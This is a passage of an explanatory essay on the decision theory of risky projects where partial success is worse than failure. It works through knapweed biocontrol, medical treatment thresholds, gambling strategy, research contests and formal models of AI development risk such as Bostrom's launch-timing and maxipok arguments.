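# When risky technology development is rational if partial success is worse than failure

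## The payoff structure and the terms needed to analyse it

In some technology projects, full success is the best outcome for the developer, but partial success is worse than failure. Whether to attempt such a project is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain. People have described missile shields, vaccines and artificial intelligence as projects of this kind. Weed control is a smaller example for which measurements exist.

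Spotted knapweed is an invasive plant in North America. To hold it down, people brought in two species of gall fly that live on knapweed. This is biological control, the use of one living thing to suppress another. The flies established themselves widely, but they are also food for deer mice, and deer mice carry Sin Nombre virus, a hantavirus that causes a serious lung disease in people. Pearson and Callaway (2006), in *Biological control agents elevate hantavirus by subsidizing deer mouse populations*, found that mice testing positive for the virus were over three times more abundant where the flies fed them. They concluded that a control agent has to suppress the pest far enough to bring down its own numbers. Flies that destroy most of the knapweed run out of knapweed to live on, and the mice lose their extra food. Flies that die out soon after release achieve nothing, but they feed no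 mice either. The trouble comes from flies that thrive on a weed that goes on thriving. (Pearson and Callaway counted infected mice, not infected people, so the added danger to humans is an inference, though a reasonable one.)

Four terms cover the position of anyone thinking of starting such a project:

- *Full success*: the project does everything its developer meant it to do. The flies suppress the knapweed and then dwindle with it.
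- *Partial success*: the project works well enough to have effects but not well enough to deliver its purpose. The flies multiply and the knapweed persists.
- *Failure*: the project produces nothing that works. The developer loses what it cost, and little else changes. The flies die out.
- *Status quo*: what the developer gets by not attempting the project. Nobody releases any flies.

"The developer" here means the person or body that makes the decision, and the payoffs reflect what the developer cares about. They include harm to bystanders only to the extent that the developer cares about it.

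### Three shapes of payoff

The possible technical results of a project range from nothing working, through something working, to everything working. In most projects the payoff rises along that order. A battery that holds four fifths of its intended charge still sells, though for less than a perfect one. Most biological control also fits this pattern. *Predicting natural enemy efficacy in biological control using ex-ante analyses* reports that people have released more than 2,000 species of natural enemy since the late nineteenth century, with partial or complete control of 226 invasive insects and 57 invasive weeds, and only ten cases of negative outcomes. It counts partial control as a good result. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* found that 91.6% of the agents released against weeds had no known effect on other species. Both papers' figures may make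 the field look somewhat safer than it is, since an effect that runs through mice is found only if somebody traps and tests the mice. Even so, the knapweed flies look like an exception in their own field, and anyone who claims that another project resembles them bears the burden of proof.

A second shape is all-or-nothing, where partial success is worth exactly as much as failure. A bridge that reaches three quarters of the way across a river carries no more traffic than no bridge at all. Projects also take this shape when the developer can discard an unwanted result at no cost, which economists call free disposal. For example, a useless prototype that can be thrown away does no more harm than having no prototype.

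The third shape is the non-monotone payoff, which does not always rise as the technical result improves. Here it falls from failure to partial success, then rises again at full success. The knapweed flies are one example, and attempts to reduce human exposure to the same virus may be another. Removing mice from a building and then mouse-proofing it ends contact between rodents and people there. *Removing Deer Mice from Buildings and the Risk for Human Exposure* (Douglass, Kuenzi and colleagues, 2003) examined removal alone in ranch buildings and found that more mice then came in, some carrying antibodies to the virus. It concluded that removal without proofing will not reduce human exposure and may increase it. If removal alone merely fails to reduce exposure, the payoff is all-or-nothing. If it increases exposure, the payoff is non-monotone, and a rancher who traps no mice is better off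 than one who traps them but does not proof the building.

Every partial success is disappointing compared with full success, whatever the shape of the payoff, and this is easily mistaken for being worse than failure. To show that a payoff is non-monotone, one has to compare the partial success with what would have happened had nothing worked, which is usually the harder comparison to make. In the cases discussed later, the payoff may drop because a half-working system provokes an opponent or displaces a working safeguard.

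### Failing and not trying

Failure and the status quo are separate outcomes. Both leave the world much as it was, but a developer who fails has spent money and years on the attempt and perhaps damaged their reputation.

Deciding whether to begin means comparing the whole attempt, with all its possible outcomes, against the status quo. The claim that partial success is worse than failure compares two outcomes of an attempt already made. Establishing that claim therefore does not show that the attempt was unwise, because the chance of full success may still have been high enough to justify it.

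Writers also place the zero point differently. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on how to value the very long-run future, defines its "baseline" or "status quo" action as one in which people waste the time or money under their control. In the terms used here, that is closer to a failure, since the resources are gone and nothing has changed. Measuring every option from that point raises each payoff by the cost of the attempt and leaves the ranking unchanged. But measuring only the attempt from that point, while giving not trying a payoff of zero, makes the attempt look better than it is by exactly its cost.

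The status quo can be assigned a payoff of zero even if it is bad. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects to comparing the development of superintelligent AI with Russian roulette, which a healthy player can decline. He compares it instead with a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, whose risk of dying from the disease accumulates without the operation. If the status quo in such a case is set to zero, a full success that also halts the decline has a higher payoff than the same success would have from a stable start.

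### Expected value and utility

An attempt can end in several ways. The standard method for a developer to weigh these outcomes together is to calculate the attempt's *expected value*, by multiplying each outcome's payoff by its probability and adding the results. The example below uses invented figures and applies throughout.

| Outcome | Payoff | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | +100 | 0.3 | +30 |
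| Failure | −10 | 0.3 | −3 |
| Partial success | −60 | 0.4 | −24 |
| Expected value of the attempt | | | +3 |
| Status quo (no attempt) | 0 | | 0 |

The figure of 3 is an average over many attempts. If a hundred developers independently made this same bet, about thirty would gain 100, thirty would lose 10 and forty would lose 60, for a combined gain of about 300. By this measure, attempting is slightly better than the status quo. But about seventy of the hundred would end up worse off than if they had not made the attempt, and the worst outcome is also the most likely. The break-even probability, the chance of full success at which attempting and not attempting are equally good, is only slightly below the assumed 0.3.

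One can find out how much of this is due to the shape of the payoff by changing only the payoff of partial success.

| Shape | Failure | Partial success | Full success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with every improvement | −10 | +30 | +100 | +39 |
| All-or-nothing | −10 | −10 | +100 | +23 |
| Non-monotone | −10 | −60 | +100 | +3 |

The technology is equally good in all three rows. A developer who mistakes a non-monotone project for an ordinary one overrates the project here by 36 points.

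The payoffs so far have no unit. They can be measured in *utility*, a scale that gives each outcome a number reflecting how much the person choosing values it. The numbers are assigned so that the gamble with the highest expected utility is the one that person prefers. Money is a poorer measure of what an outcome is worth to somebody, because losing one's only house hurts more than gaining a second one pleases. The zero and the size of the unit of utility are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, so only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes matter.

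The choice of utility scale can determine which policy is best, even when the technology and its risks stay the same. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk each year of killing everyone, a risk figure he says is made up. Society must decide only how long to run it. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by about 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that utility has a ceiling, the best policy under one standard utility function is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. In the running example, every point of payoff counts equally until attitudes to risk are introduced, so expected value and expected utility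 agree until then.

### Two-outcome bets in writing on AI risk

In Jones's model, AI leads to either growth or extinction. This is a *two-outcome bet*, an attempt that can end only in success or in one kind of failure, and much of the formal writing on AI risk has this form. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple example. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The winning team's project succeeds with probability *s*, giving that team a payoff of 1, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, giving it a payoff of 0. The AI works in both cases, so the model excludes projects that produce nothing and systems that only partly work.

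Recent models also have only two technical outcomes, safety and catastrophe. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models laboratories that race for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them have at stake. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop and face a single kind of disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists three outcomes for a state: a safe win, a safe loss to the rival, and catastrophe. The first two differ only in who wins, so the technical outcome is still either safety or catastrophe.

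Counting the possible outcomes therefore doesn't show whether partial success is worse than failure. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers scenarios ranging from cornucopia to human extinction, and a range like that may or may not have this feature. This report uses *three-outcome bet* to mean an attempt that can end in full success, partial success or failure, where partial success is the worst of the three.

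A developer needs to know more when partial success is a separate outcome. In a two-outcome bet with fixed payoffs, one probability settles whether the bet is worth taking. In his simplest calculation, for example, Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive and assumes they would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If *x* is the risk that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. In the running example, by contrast, knowing that full success has a probability of 0.3 is not enough to tell whether the attempt is a good bet. If the other 0.7 were all failure, the attempt would be worth 30 − 7 = +23. If it were all partial success, the attempt would be worth 30 − 42 = −12.

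A model of a three-outcome bet that omits partial success may miss the worst outcome, because partial success is middling in technical quality but worth less than either success or failure. Omitting middle outcomes would be reasonable if nearly all possible futures were either close to the best or close to worthless, since one would then do well to maximise the chance of avoiding catastrophe and ignore the rest. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy and rejects it. In its example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but would also reduce the value of civilisation by 5% ever after. If an undiminished future is worth 100, refusing the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95, yet the rule of maximising the chance of survival favours accepting. The outcome neglected in this example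 is a future of middling value, rather than one worse than both alternatives.

How likely must full success be before a lone developer should take such a bet? Can more effort make the project worth less, and can a wider spread of possible results make it worth more? How much does the answer depend on the developer's attitude to risk? Another question is factual: whether partial success with missile shields, nuclear programmes, driver assistance, imperfect vaccines and nearly aligned AI is really worse than failure, or only disappointing. The bet also changes if the developer can test a result before using it, can undo it afterwards, or has rivals.

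## When a lone developer should take the bet

Take a developer who has no rivals and wants only the highest expected value. Let *p* be the chance of full success, *G* the gain from full success and *s* the payoff of the status quo. Let *D* be the average loss when the attempt misses full success, written as a positive number. The attempt is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*D*, so it beats the status quo when

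*pG* − (1 − *p*)*D* > *s*

Adding *D* to both sides and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > (*s* + *D*) / (*G* + *D*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Its numerator is how much worse an average miss is than not trying, and its denominator is the gap between full success and an average miss.

In the running example a failure costs 10 and a partial success costs 60, so *D* depends on how often a miss is partial. With the status quo at zero, the break-even probability moves a long way:

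| Share of misses that are partial | Average loss *D* | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9.1% |
| Half | 35 | 25.9% |
| All | 60 | 37.5% |

In the running example, four of every seven misses are partial successes, so *D* is about 38.6 and the break-even probability is 27.8%, just under the assumed 30%.

A developer with a 20% chance of full success should go ahead if the remaining 80% is all failure, but not if it is split evenly between failure and partial success.

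Medical theory has the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, which is to treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). Here *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't, so the threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. Substituting *G* − *s* for *B* and *s* + *D* for *H* gives the formula above. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors have not widely used the model, and that its thresholds differ from those seen in practice. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023), doctors usually weigh benefit against harm by intuition. They may treat malaria at a fairly low probability because it can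 kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

### What a bad status quo changes

If half the misses are partial, lowering the payoff of not trying from zero to −20 reduces the numerator from 35 to 15 and the break-even probability from 25.9% to 11.1%. The same technology is worth trying at a lower chance of success because the developer's alternative is worse.

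This calculation leaves the payoffs of the attempt where they were, and that needs some justification. A failed project changes little, so a developer who starts in a bad position and fails will usually still be in it, and poorer. The full drop to 11.1% requires the attempt to remove the 20-point loss even when nothing works. That can happen. A laboratory might lose its funding unless it starts the project, and keep it whether or not the project succeeds. But in many cases the original trouble survives some of the outcomes:

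| Outcomes that still carry the 20-point loss | Failure | Partial success | Full success | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | −60 | +100 | 11.1% |
| Failure | −30 | −60 | +100 | 17.2% |
| Failure and partial success | −30 | −80 | +100 | 22.6% |
| All three | −30 | −80 | +80 | 25.9% |

In the last row the bad status quo makes no difference, because the developer suffers the same loss whatever happens. So a bad status quo favours an attempt only to the extent that the attempt could end it. (Rivals can also make the status quo worse, which is a separate problem.)

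People who argue from a bad status quo often go further and say that they have nothing to lose. *Nothing to lose* (2020), an interview study of patients with incurable cancer and the staff caring for them, found that this was the central reasoning of both patients and staff when patients consented to trials. Three patients declined a trial and chose standard chemotherapy, which seemed safer to them. They also felt that they had nothing to lose by saying no.

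Dying patients still have something to lose. *An analysis of common ethical justifications for compassionate use programs* (2016) points out that patients who receive experimental drugs outside a trial may spend their last days in unnecessary pain, be exploited, or pay for a drug that doesn't work. An experimental drug can fail by doing nothing, or it can take away some of the patient's remaining time or comfort. *The 'false hope' argument in discussions on expanded access to investigational drugs* (2022) accepts that the drugs can do this harm, but notes that access programs don't usually involve drugs in the earliest phase of testing, although critics' examples may suggest that they do.

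None of this refutes the weaker claim that a terminal illness should lower the bar. *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* defends that claim, arguing that statistical thresholds for drug approval are far more conservative than is best for terminally ill patients. That may be right, but the bar for these patients would still be above zero.

The mistake in "nothing to lose" is to treat a poor status quo as the worst possible outcome. In the example with *s* = −20, a developer who makes this mistake assumes that partial success can't be worse than −20. Failures at −10 and partial successes at −20 would average −15, which is better than the status quo, so the attempt would look worthwhile even with no chance of full success. But the payoff of partial success is actually −60, so the attempt needs an 11.1% chance of full success to match the status quo. The average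 miss would be no worse than the status quo only if *s* were −35 or lower, and no outcome would be worse only if *s* were −60 or lower.

Even an appalling status quo may leave a great deal to lose. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a future in which huge numbers of beings live long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can leave that future alone or create a technology that will either bring civilisation to a painless end beforehand or produce the same future with ten times as many victims. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the payoffs are −1 for the status quo, 0 for the painless end and −10 for the larger hell. The formula gives (−1 + 10)/(0 + 10), so the gamble needs a 90% chance of the painless end. (The essay has the probability of the painless end below 0.1, which looks like a slip: 0.1 is the highest acceptable chance of the larger hell.)

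Bostrom's two-outcome calculation about superintelligence also starts from a bad status quo. In the notation used here, *G* is 1,400, *s* is 40 and *D* is zero, so the break-even chance of success is just under 3%. It is this low mainly because success would be worth so much. Bostrom also considers a success that adds only 20 years, for an expected 60 instead of 40. If life is equally good either way, the chance of success would then have to exceed two in three.

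Bostrom lets the quality of life differ before and after AI, but both weights are positive, so his model contains no outcome worse than death. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten unsuccessful launches left people alive for 1,400 years in a state as bad as life after a successful launch would be good. *D* would be 140, and the break-even chance of success would rise to 11.7%, four times as high. If half of unsuccessful launches had that result, it would be about 35%. Bostrom instead suggests that the tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence, meaning one whose goals are not the intended ones, could be even higher than 97% and plausibly 100%, because such a system might not kill everyone. This assumes that the survivors would be better off than the dead, which anyone who thinks partial success is the worst outcome would deny.

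The decision also depends on whose interests count. Binder (2021, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*) was surprised at how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and thought that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept higher risks. His model, too, has only two outcomes. Bostrom writes that, among people now alive, those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and should generally want an earlier launch than comfortable people. When a commenter objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, Bostrom replied that he would not defend this standpoint as the one to adopt all things considered.

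Another problem with the 3% figure is that it compares launching now with never launching. A developer who holds off today can usually launch later, and that option is part of the status quo. In the simplest version of Bostrom's own timing model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying of other causes. If the risk falls by 10% a year, his formula for the best launch date implies that immediate launch is best only if the present risk is below about 19%. At a risk of 50%, it is best to wait about nine years. The required chance of success therefore rises from 3% to about 81% when the alternative is waiting for the best moment rather than never launching. Similarly, a patient with heart disease may be right to accept a dangerous operation but wrong to have it this week if a better surgeon arrives next month.

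### Maximising the chance of success

A developer choosing between several projects could skip this analysis and pick the one most likely to succeed. Bostrom proposed a version of this approach, called maxipok, for people acting in the interests of humanity at large. Under this rule, they would maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent, drastic loss of its potential.

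The rule works for two-outcome bets when the payoffs *G* and *D* are the same for every project. The value of an attempt is −*D* + *p*(*G* + *D*), which then rises only with *p*. The rule compares attempts with each other and not with the status quo, so the developer still has to check that the best project clears the break-even probability.

With three outcomes, *D* can differ between projects, and the rule fails. Compare two projects with the running payoffs:

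| | Full success | Partial success | Failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 40% | 60% | 0% | +4 |
| Project B | 30% | 0% | 70% | +23 |

Project A is more likely to succeed than Project B, but its expected value is 19 points lower. Its extra ten percentage points of success add 11 points, because they replace failures at −10 with successes at +100. But A misses 60% of the time, and each miss is worth 50 points less than one of B's, which subtracts 30 points. A would have the higher expected value only if fewer than about 37% of its misses were partial successes.

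These payoffs also determine how much chance of success the developer should give up to make partial success less likely. Shifting one percentage point of probability from success to failure loses 1.1, while shifting one from partial success to failure gains 0.5. The developer should therefore accept a design change that shifts one point from success to failure if it also shifts more than 2.2 points from partial success to failure. Somebody who looks only at the chance of success would reject every such change.

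The rule still fails if only partial success counts as a catastrophe and everything else counts as OK. It then correctly ranks B above A, but it ranks B equal to doing nothing, since neither carries any risk of partial success. Yet B is worth 23 points more than doing nothing. If B had even a 1% chance of partial success, the rule would rank doing nothing above it.

Maxipok itself has the same fault, as the example of a strong world government in *Beyond Existential Risk* shows. The essay splits an action's value into the part that comes from changing the chance of catastrophe and the part that comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. The world government scores +1 on the first part and −5 on the second, but only the +1 counts under maxipok. The neglected part here is the value of surviving, while in the choice between projects A and B it is the value of missing.

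Bostrom described Maxipok as at best a rule of thumb, so its defenders can fairly say that nobody offered it as a law. A reply to the forum post *Against Maxipok* (2026) calls it a heuristic, which can be useful or useless but not true or false. As a heuristic, it is only as good as the evidence for Dichotomy, the assumption that nothing important lies between the best futures and the worthless ones.

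The rule can still fail when the developer is unsure about that evidence. Suppose the developer thinks partial success is equally likely to mean a loss of 60 or a loss of only 10, the same as failure. The expected loss from partial success is then 35, which raises Project A's expected value to 19. That is still below B's 23, so the developer should choose B even though it is less likely to succeed.

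### When the probabilities are guesses

Nobody has records of thousands of similar projects to estimate these probabilities from, so a developer will usually have to guess. The table shows the expected value of the running bet under several guesses, with the status quo set at zero.

| Chance of full success | No misses partial | Half of misses partial | All misses partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +12 | −8 | −28 |
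| 30% | +23 | +5.5 | −12 |
| 40% | +34 | +19 | +4 |

A developer who could justify the estimates in any cell of this table can't tell whether to go ahead, but even rough estimates are sometimes enough. With these payoffs, the attempt is worth making if the chance of full success is above 37.5% and not worth making if it is below 9.1%, regardless of how many misses would be partial successes rather than failures. The developer needs to know that split only if the chance of full success is between those figures.

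Vagueness about *p* doesn't in itself matter to a developer who cares only about expected value. In the middle column, someone who thinks 20% and 40% equally likely should value the attempt at 5.5, the average of −8 and +19, just as someone who is sure of 30% would. (This holds when the share of partial misses doesn't vary with *p*. A developer who dislikes risk may also see the two cases differently.) A guess that is wrong on average can reverse the decision. In the original example, where the margin is 3 points, this happens if the true chance of full success is 27% instead of 30%, or if a partial success is worth −68 instead of −60. Optimism about the prize matters as well. If half the misses are partial and full success turns out to be worth 50 rather than 100, the break-even probability rises from 25.9% to 41.2%.

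A developer can get the guesses wrong by counting the same fact twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that the threshold formula requires probabilities and payoffs to be independent. In their example, doctors diagnose recurrent blood clots by finding a new clot, which is also what treatment is meant to prevent, so the risk of a clot can be counted in both the probability of disease and the value of the outcome. A developer makes a similar mistake by lowering the estimated chance of full success because partial success would be dreadful, and then also deducting the full 60 points for partial success.

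Choosing between projects introduces an error in the other direction. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if none of their estimates is biased. The top option is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. In their example, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. If the errors had a standard deviation of 10 points on the scale used here, the highest estimate for three worthless projects would average 8.5 points. A developer who chose the running bet from several candidates, with errors of that size, would have little reason to believe it was worth 3 points.

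## Why more effort can lower a project's value and more spread can raise it

So far the chances of full success, partial success and failure have been fixed, but a developer can usually change them by spending more or choosing another method. To see the effect, we can measure the technical result on a single scale. Below 0 nothing works, from 0 to 2 something works but not well enough, and above 2 everything works. The result is random and follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of *m* and a standard deviation of 1, so about two results in three land within 1 of the average. More effort raises *m*.

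With the running payoffs of −10 for failure, −60 for partial success and +100 for full success, the attempt has these values:

| Average result *m* | Failure | Partial success | Full success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.0% | −11.1 |
| −1 | 84.1% | 15.7% | 0.1% | −17.7 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 2.3% | −31.4 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 68.3% | 15.9% | −26.7 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 47.7% | 50.0% | +21.1 |
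| 3 | 0.1% | 15.7% | 84.1% | +74.7 |

A project with an average of *m* = −2 almost always fails, so its value is only slightly below −10, the value of certain failure. Raising *m* to 0 with more funding increases the chance of full success by about two percentage points and the chance of partial success by 45, which lowers the project's value by 20 points. The value is lowest, at −34.0, when *m* is about 0.42. It reaches zero, the value of the status quo, only when *m* is about 1.64 and the chance of full success is 36%.

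The knapweed flies show how this could happen. Suppose a biologist breeds hardier flies that survive release more often but do no more damage to the weed. The flies are better by any technical measure, and the main effect is to turn failures into partial successes. (Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has suggested a curve of this shape for research on aligning AI with human values.)

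### When a little more effort helps

A small increase in *m* slides the whole bell curve to the right. Some results that would have fallen just short of 2 now pass it, and each of these gains 160 points, the distance from −60 to +100. Some results that would have fallen just short of 0 also pass that threshold, and each of these loses 50 points. The number of results that cross a threshold depends on the height of the curve there, which statisticians call the density. Extra effort therefore raises the project's value only if

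160 × (density at 2) > 50 × (density at 0)

At *m* = 0, the density is 0.054 at the success threshold and 0.399 at the failure threshold. The marginal gain from turning partial successes into full ones (the left side) is 8.6, and the marginal loss from turning failures into partial successes (the right side) is 19.9, so more effort lowers the project's value. At *m* = 1, both densities are 0.242. The gain is then 38.7 and the loss is 12.1, so more effort raises the value. The gain and loss are equal when the density at the success threshold is 31% of the density at the failure threshold.

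This rule only compares the present level of effort with slightly more or slightly less. At *m* = 1 it favours more effort, although the project is worth −26.7 and a small increase would leave it far below zero. At *m* = 0 it favours less effort, although a developer who could reach *m* = 3 would gain 106 points. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, give the same warning about their comparisons of research projects. They choose cost functions that rule out problems of this shape, and say that without that assumption their results are only local and may reveal little about the best choice overall.

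Suppose a project starts at *m* = −2 and the effort to raise *m* by one unit subtracts 10 points from the project's value. The best plan is to raise *m* to about 3.9, for a net value of about 36. As the deduction per unit grows, the best *m* falls slowly, reaching about 3.65 when the deduction is 16.3 points. Above that, no amount of effort is worthwhile, and the developer should not begin. Stopping at 1 or 2 is never the best plan, whatever the deduction. The developer should therefore fund such a project heavily or not at all, and a committee that compromises on half the requested budget may pick the worst option.

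One exception is learning, since modest spending can be worthwhile for what it reveals. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (Balmaceda, 2025) models a firm that can implement an innovation of uncertain value, reject it or keep learning about it. Suppose full effort would bring the running project to *m* = 3 if the idea is sound but only to *m* = 0 if it isn't, and the two are equally likely. Going ahead without checking is worth 21.7. Finding out first, and dropping the project if the idea is unsound, is worth 37.3, so a study that settles the question is worth nearly 16 points to the developer. This holds only if the study doesn't itself release a half-working product, as a field trial of flies might.

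Uncertainty about the thresholds can also make moderate effort worthwhile. In the table, the developer knows that full success starts at 2. If it is equally likely to start at 1 or at 3, the dip in value remains but is shallower, with an attempt at *m* = 0 worth −22.2 instead of −31.4. If it is equally likely to start at 0 or at 4, the dip disappears. A result that just passes 0 then has an even chance of being a full success, so it is worth +20 on average, 30 points better than a failure. Every increase in effort now raises the project's value, and even at *m* = 0 the attempt is worth +5. The average threshold is 2 in both cases, but the dip disappears only in the second, where there may be no range of partial success to cross.

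### What a wider spread does

A developer can also change how widely the possible results vary around their average. An established method gives predictable results, while an untried one may do much better or much worse. Suzuki (2010), in *Competitive Problem Solving and the Optimal Prize Schemes*, gives the race to sequence the human genome as an example. The US National Institutes of Health used a well-known, safe method, and Celera Genomics used a new one of unknown effectiveness.

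Tripling the standard deviation, without changing the average, has this effect on the running project:

| Average result *m* | Value with standard deviation 1 | Value with standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −11.1 | −8.0 |
| −1 | −17.7 | −3.1 |
| 0 | −31.4 | +5.4 |
| 1 | −26.7 | +17.6 |
| 2 | +21.1 | +32.6 |
| 3 | +74.7 | +48.8 |

At *m* = 0, the wider spread turns a bad bet into a slightly good one. The chance of failure stays at 50%, but the chance of full success rises from 2.3% to 25.2%, and the chance of partial success falls by the same amount. At *m* = 2, the chance of full success stays at 50%, but the project still gains 11 points because many partial successes become failures.

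At *m* = 3 the wider spread is worse. The average result is already well above the success threshold, so a wider spread puts more results below it. The chance of full success falls from 84% to 63%, and both other outcomes become more likely. Of these two spreads, the narrower is better for the developer once *m* is above about 2.26.

If the average result *m* lies between 0 and 2, a narrower spread makes partial success more likely, even though reducing variability normally reduces risk. At *m* = 1 with no spread, partial success is certain. Anyone whose average result falls in that range should want more spread, whatever their attitude to risk, because a wider bell curve centred there moves probability from partial success, the worst outcome, to results above 2 and below 0. If the average is exactly 0 or 2, the probability beyond that threshold stays the same and only the probability beyond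 the other threshold rises.

New methods often have a lower average and a wider spread. In this example, a developer at *m* = 2 could let the average fall to about 1.25 in exchange for tripling the standard deviation and break even. A developer at *m* = 0 could accept any fall. With a standard deviation of 3, the project is never worth less than about −10.9, however low its average, because nearly all the misses of a very bad project are failures that do little damage.

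That also weakens the rule about funding heavily or not at all. For a standard deviation of *σ*, the project's value is lowest when *m* is about 1 − 0.58*σ*². At *σ* = 3, the low point is at *m* = −4.2, and the dip is less than a point deep. So moderate funding is a mistake mainly when the developer can predict the result fairly well.

### Giving up a certain partial success

Suppose a developer is certain to end with a partial success, worth −60, but can exchange it for a lottery between failure, worth −10, and full success. Anyone should accept, even if the chance of full success is one in a thousand. This is a dominance argument, because the lottery leaves the developer better off however it turns out. Neither the probabilities nor the developer's attitude to risk matters.

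The argument requires that partial success be worse than failure and that the lottery contain nothing worse than partial success. It does not extend to a developer who only might end with a partial success. At *m* = 3, the wider spread raises the chance of partial success from 15.7% to 21.1%, so dominance gives no reason to choose the wider spread.

Economists usually explain gambling in another way. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage's 1948 paper, the focus of Schilirò's *Economics versus psychology* (2017), used expected utility to explain why the same person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They proposed a utility curve that flattens out at low and high incomes, with a *convex* stretch in between where each extra dollar adds more utility than the one before. A family on that stretch might gamble for the chance of moving up a social class. But utility still rises with every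 dollar, so a family that loses is worse off than if it had kept its money.

The *concave envelope* gives a way to compare the two cases. It is the lowest curve that lies on or above every payoff and never gets steeper from left to right. Its height at any average technical result is the best expected payoff of any lottery with that average. Suppose there are only three technical results, with partial success exactly halfway between failure and full success. An even lottery between failure and full success then has the same average technical result as a certain partial success. Its expected payoff is (−10 + 100)/2 = 45, which is the height of the midpoint of a straight line from failure to full success.

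| Shape of payoff | Certain partial success | Even lottery | Gain from the lottery | Chance of full success needed to justify a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with every improvement | +30 | +45 | 15 | 36.4% |
| All-or-nothing | −10 | +45 | 55 | Any |
| Non-monotone | −60 | +45 | 105 | None |

In the first row, the lottery is better on average, but half the time it leaves the developer 40 points worse off than the partial success, so a cautious developer could reasonably refuse it. If the partial success were worth +60, it would lie above the straight line, the envelope would pass through it, and even a developer who cared only about expected value should refuse. In the last row, a cautious developer has no reason to refuse, even if the lottery offers no chance of full success, because certain failure would be 50 points better than the partial success.

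Shepp (2009) describes a well-known all-or-nothing problem in the mathematics of gambling. A gambler owes the mafia one unit of money and will be killed unless he repays it all. He has less than one unit, and a casino offers him a bet that is unfavourable on average. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that he can do no better than *bold play*, which means staking everything he has on every bet, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

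For example, suppose he has half of what he owes and a 45% chance of winning each even-money bet. If he stakes everything at once, he has a 45% chance of surviving. If he instead stakes a tenth of the debt each time until he is ruined or can pay, his chance falls to about 27%. If he stakes a hundredth each time, it falls to about one in 23,000. Small bets let the casino's advantage accumulate, and he is unlikely to have a lucky run long enough to overcome it.

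Even for this gambler, Shepp notes, other strategies can do as well as bold play. According to *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, bold play is not necessarily optimal under some limits on the stake, such as a cap of 0.3 of the target in an even-money game. Chen (2012) considers inflation, which gives the gambler a reason to hurry because the target moves further away as he plays, and finds that bold play remains optimal for unfavourable even-money bets. If the gambler doesn't know the odds, there are strategies that come close to the best result whatever the probability of winning (Berry, Heath and Sudderth, 1974, *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*).

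A developer whose average result is below the success threshold has a similar reason to want spread, since results close to that average would fall short. But the gambler is killed whether he ends with nothing or with nine tenths of the debt, while for the developer in the running example, coming close is 50 points worse than ending with nothing.

### Contests that reward the best result

Competition can give researchers another reason to choose projects with a wider spread of outcomes, even when a mediocre result does no harm. Dasgupta and Maskin model two firms that each choose a research project. The firm with the better result collects that result's full value, and the other gets nothing. Society also uses only the better result.

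In Dasgupta and Maskin's example, one firm's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. The other firm can choose the same range or a range from 3 to 6, which has the same average. The wider range leaves that firm's chance of winning at one half, but its winning results are better on average, so its expected earnings rise from 2.33 to 2.61. Its rival's expected earnings fall from 2.33 to 2.28. Society gets the better of the two results, and the expected value of that result rises by 0.22. The firm would therefore pay up to 0.28 for the wider range, although society gains only 0.22 from it. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that firms take excessive risks in such contests, provided that very good results are likely enough. In this example the extra spread also benefits society, and the excess is in how much the firm would pay for it.

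Other economists disagree about whether competition leads to too much risk:

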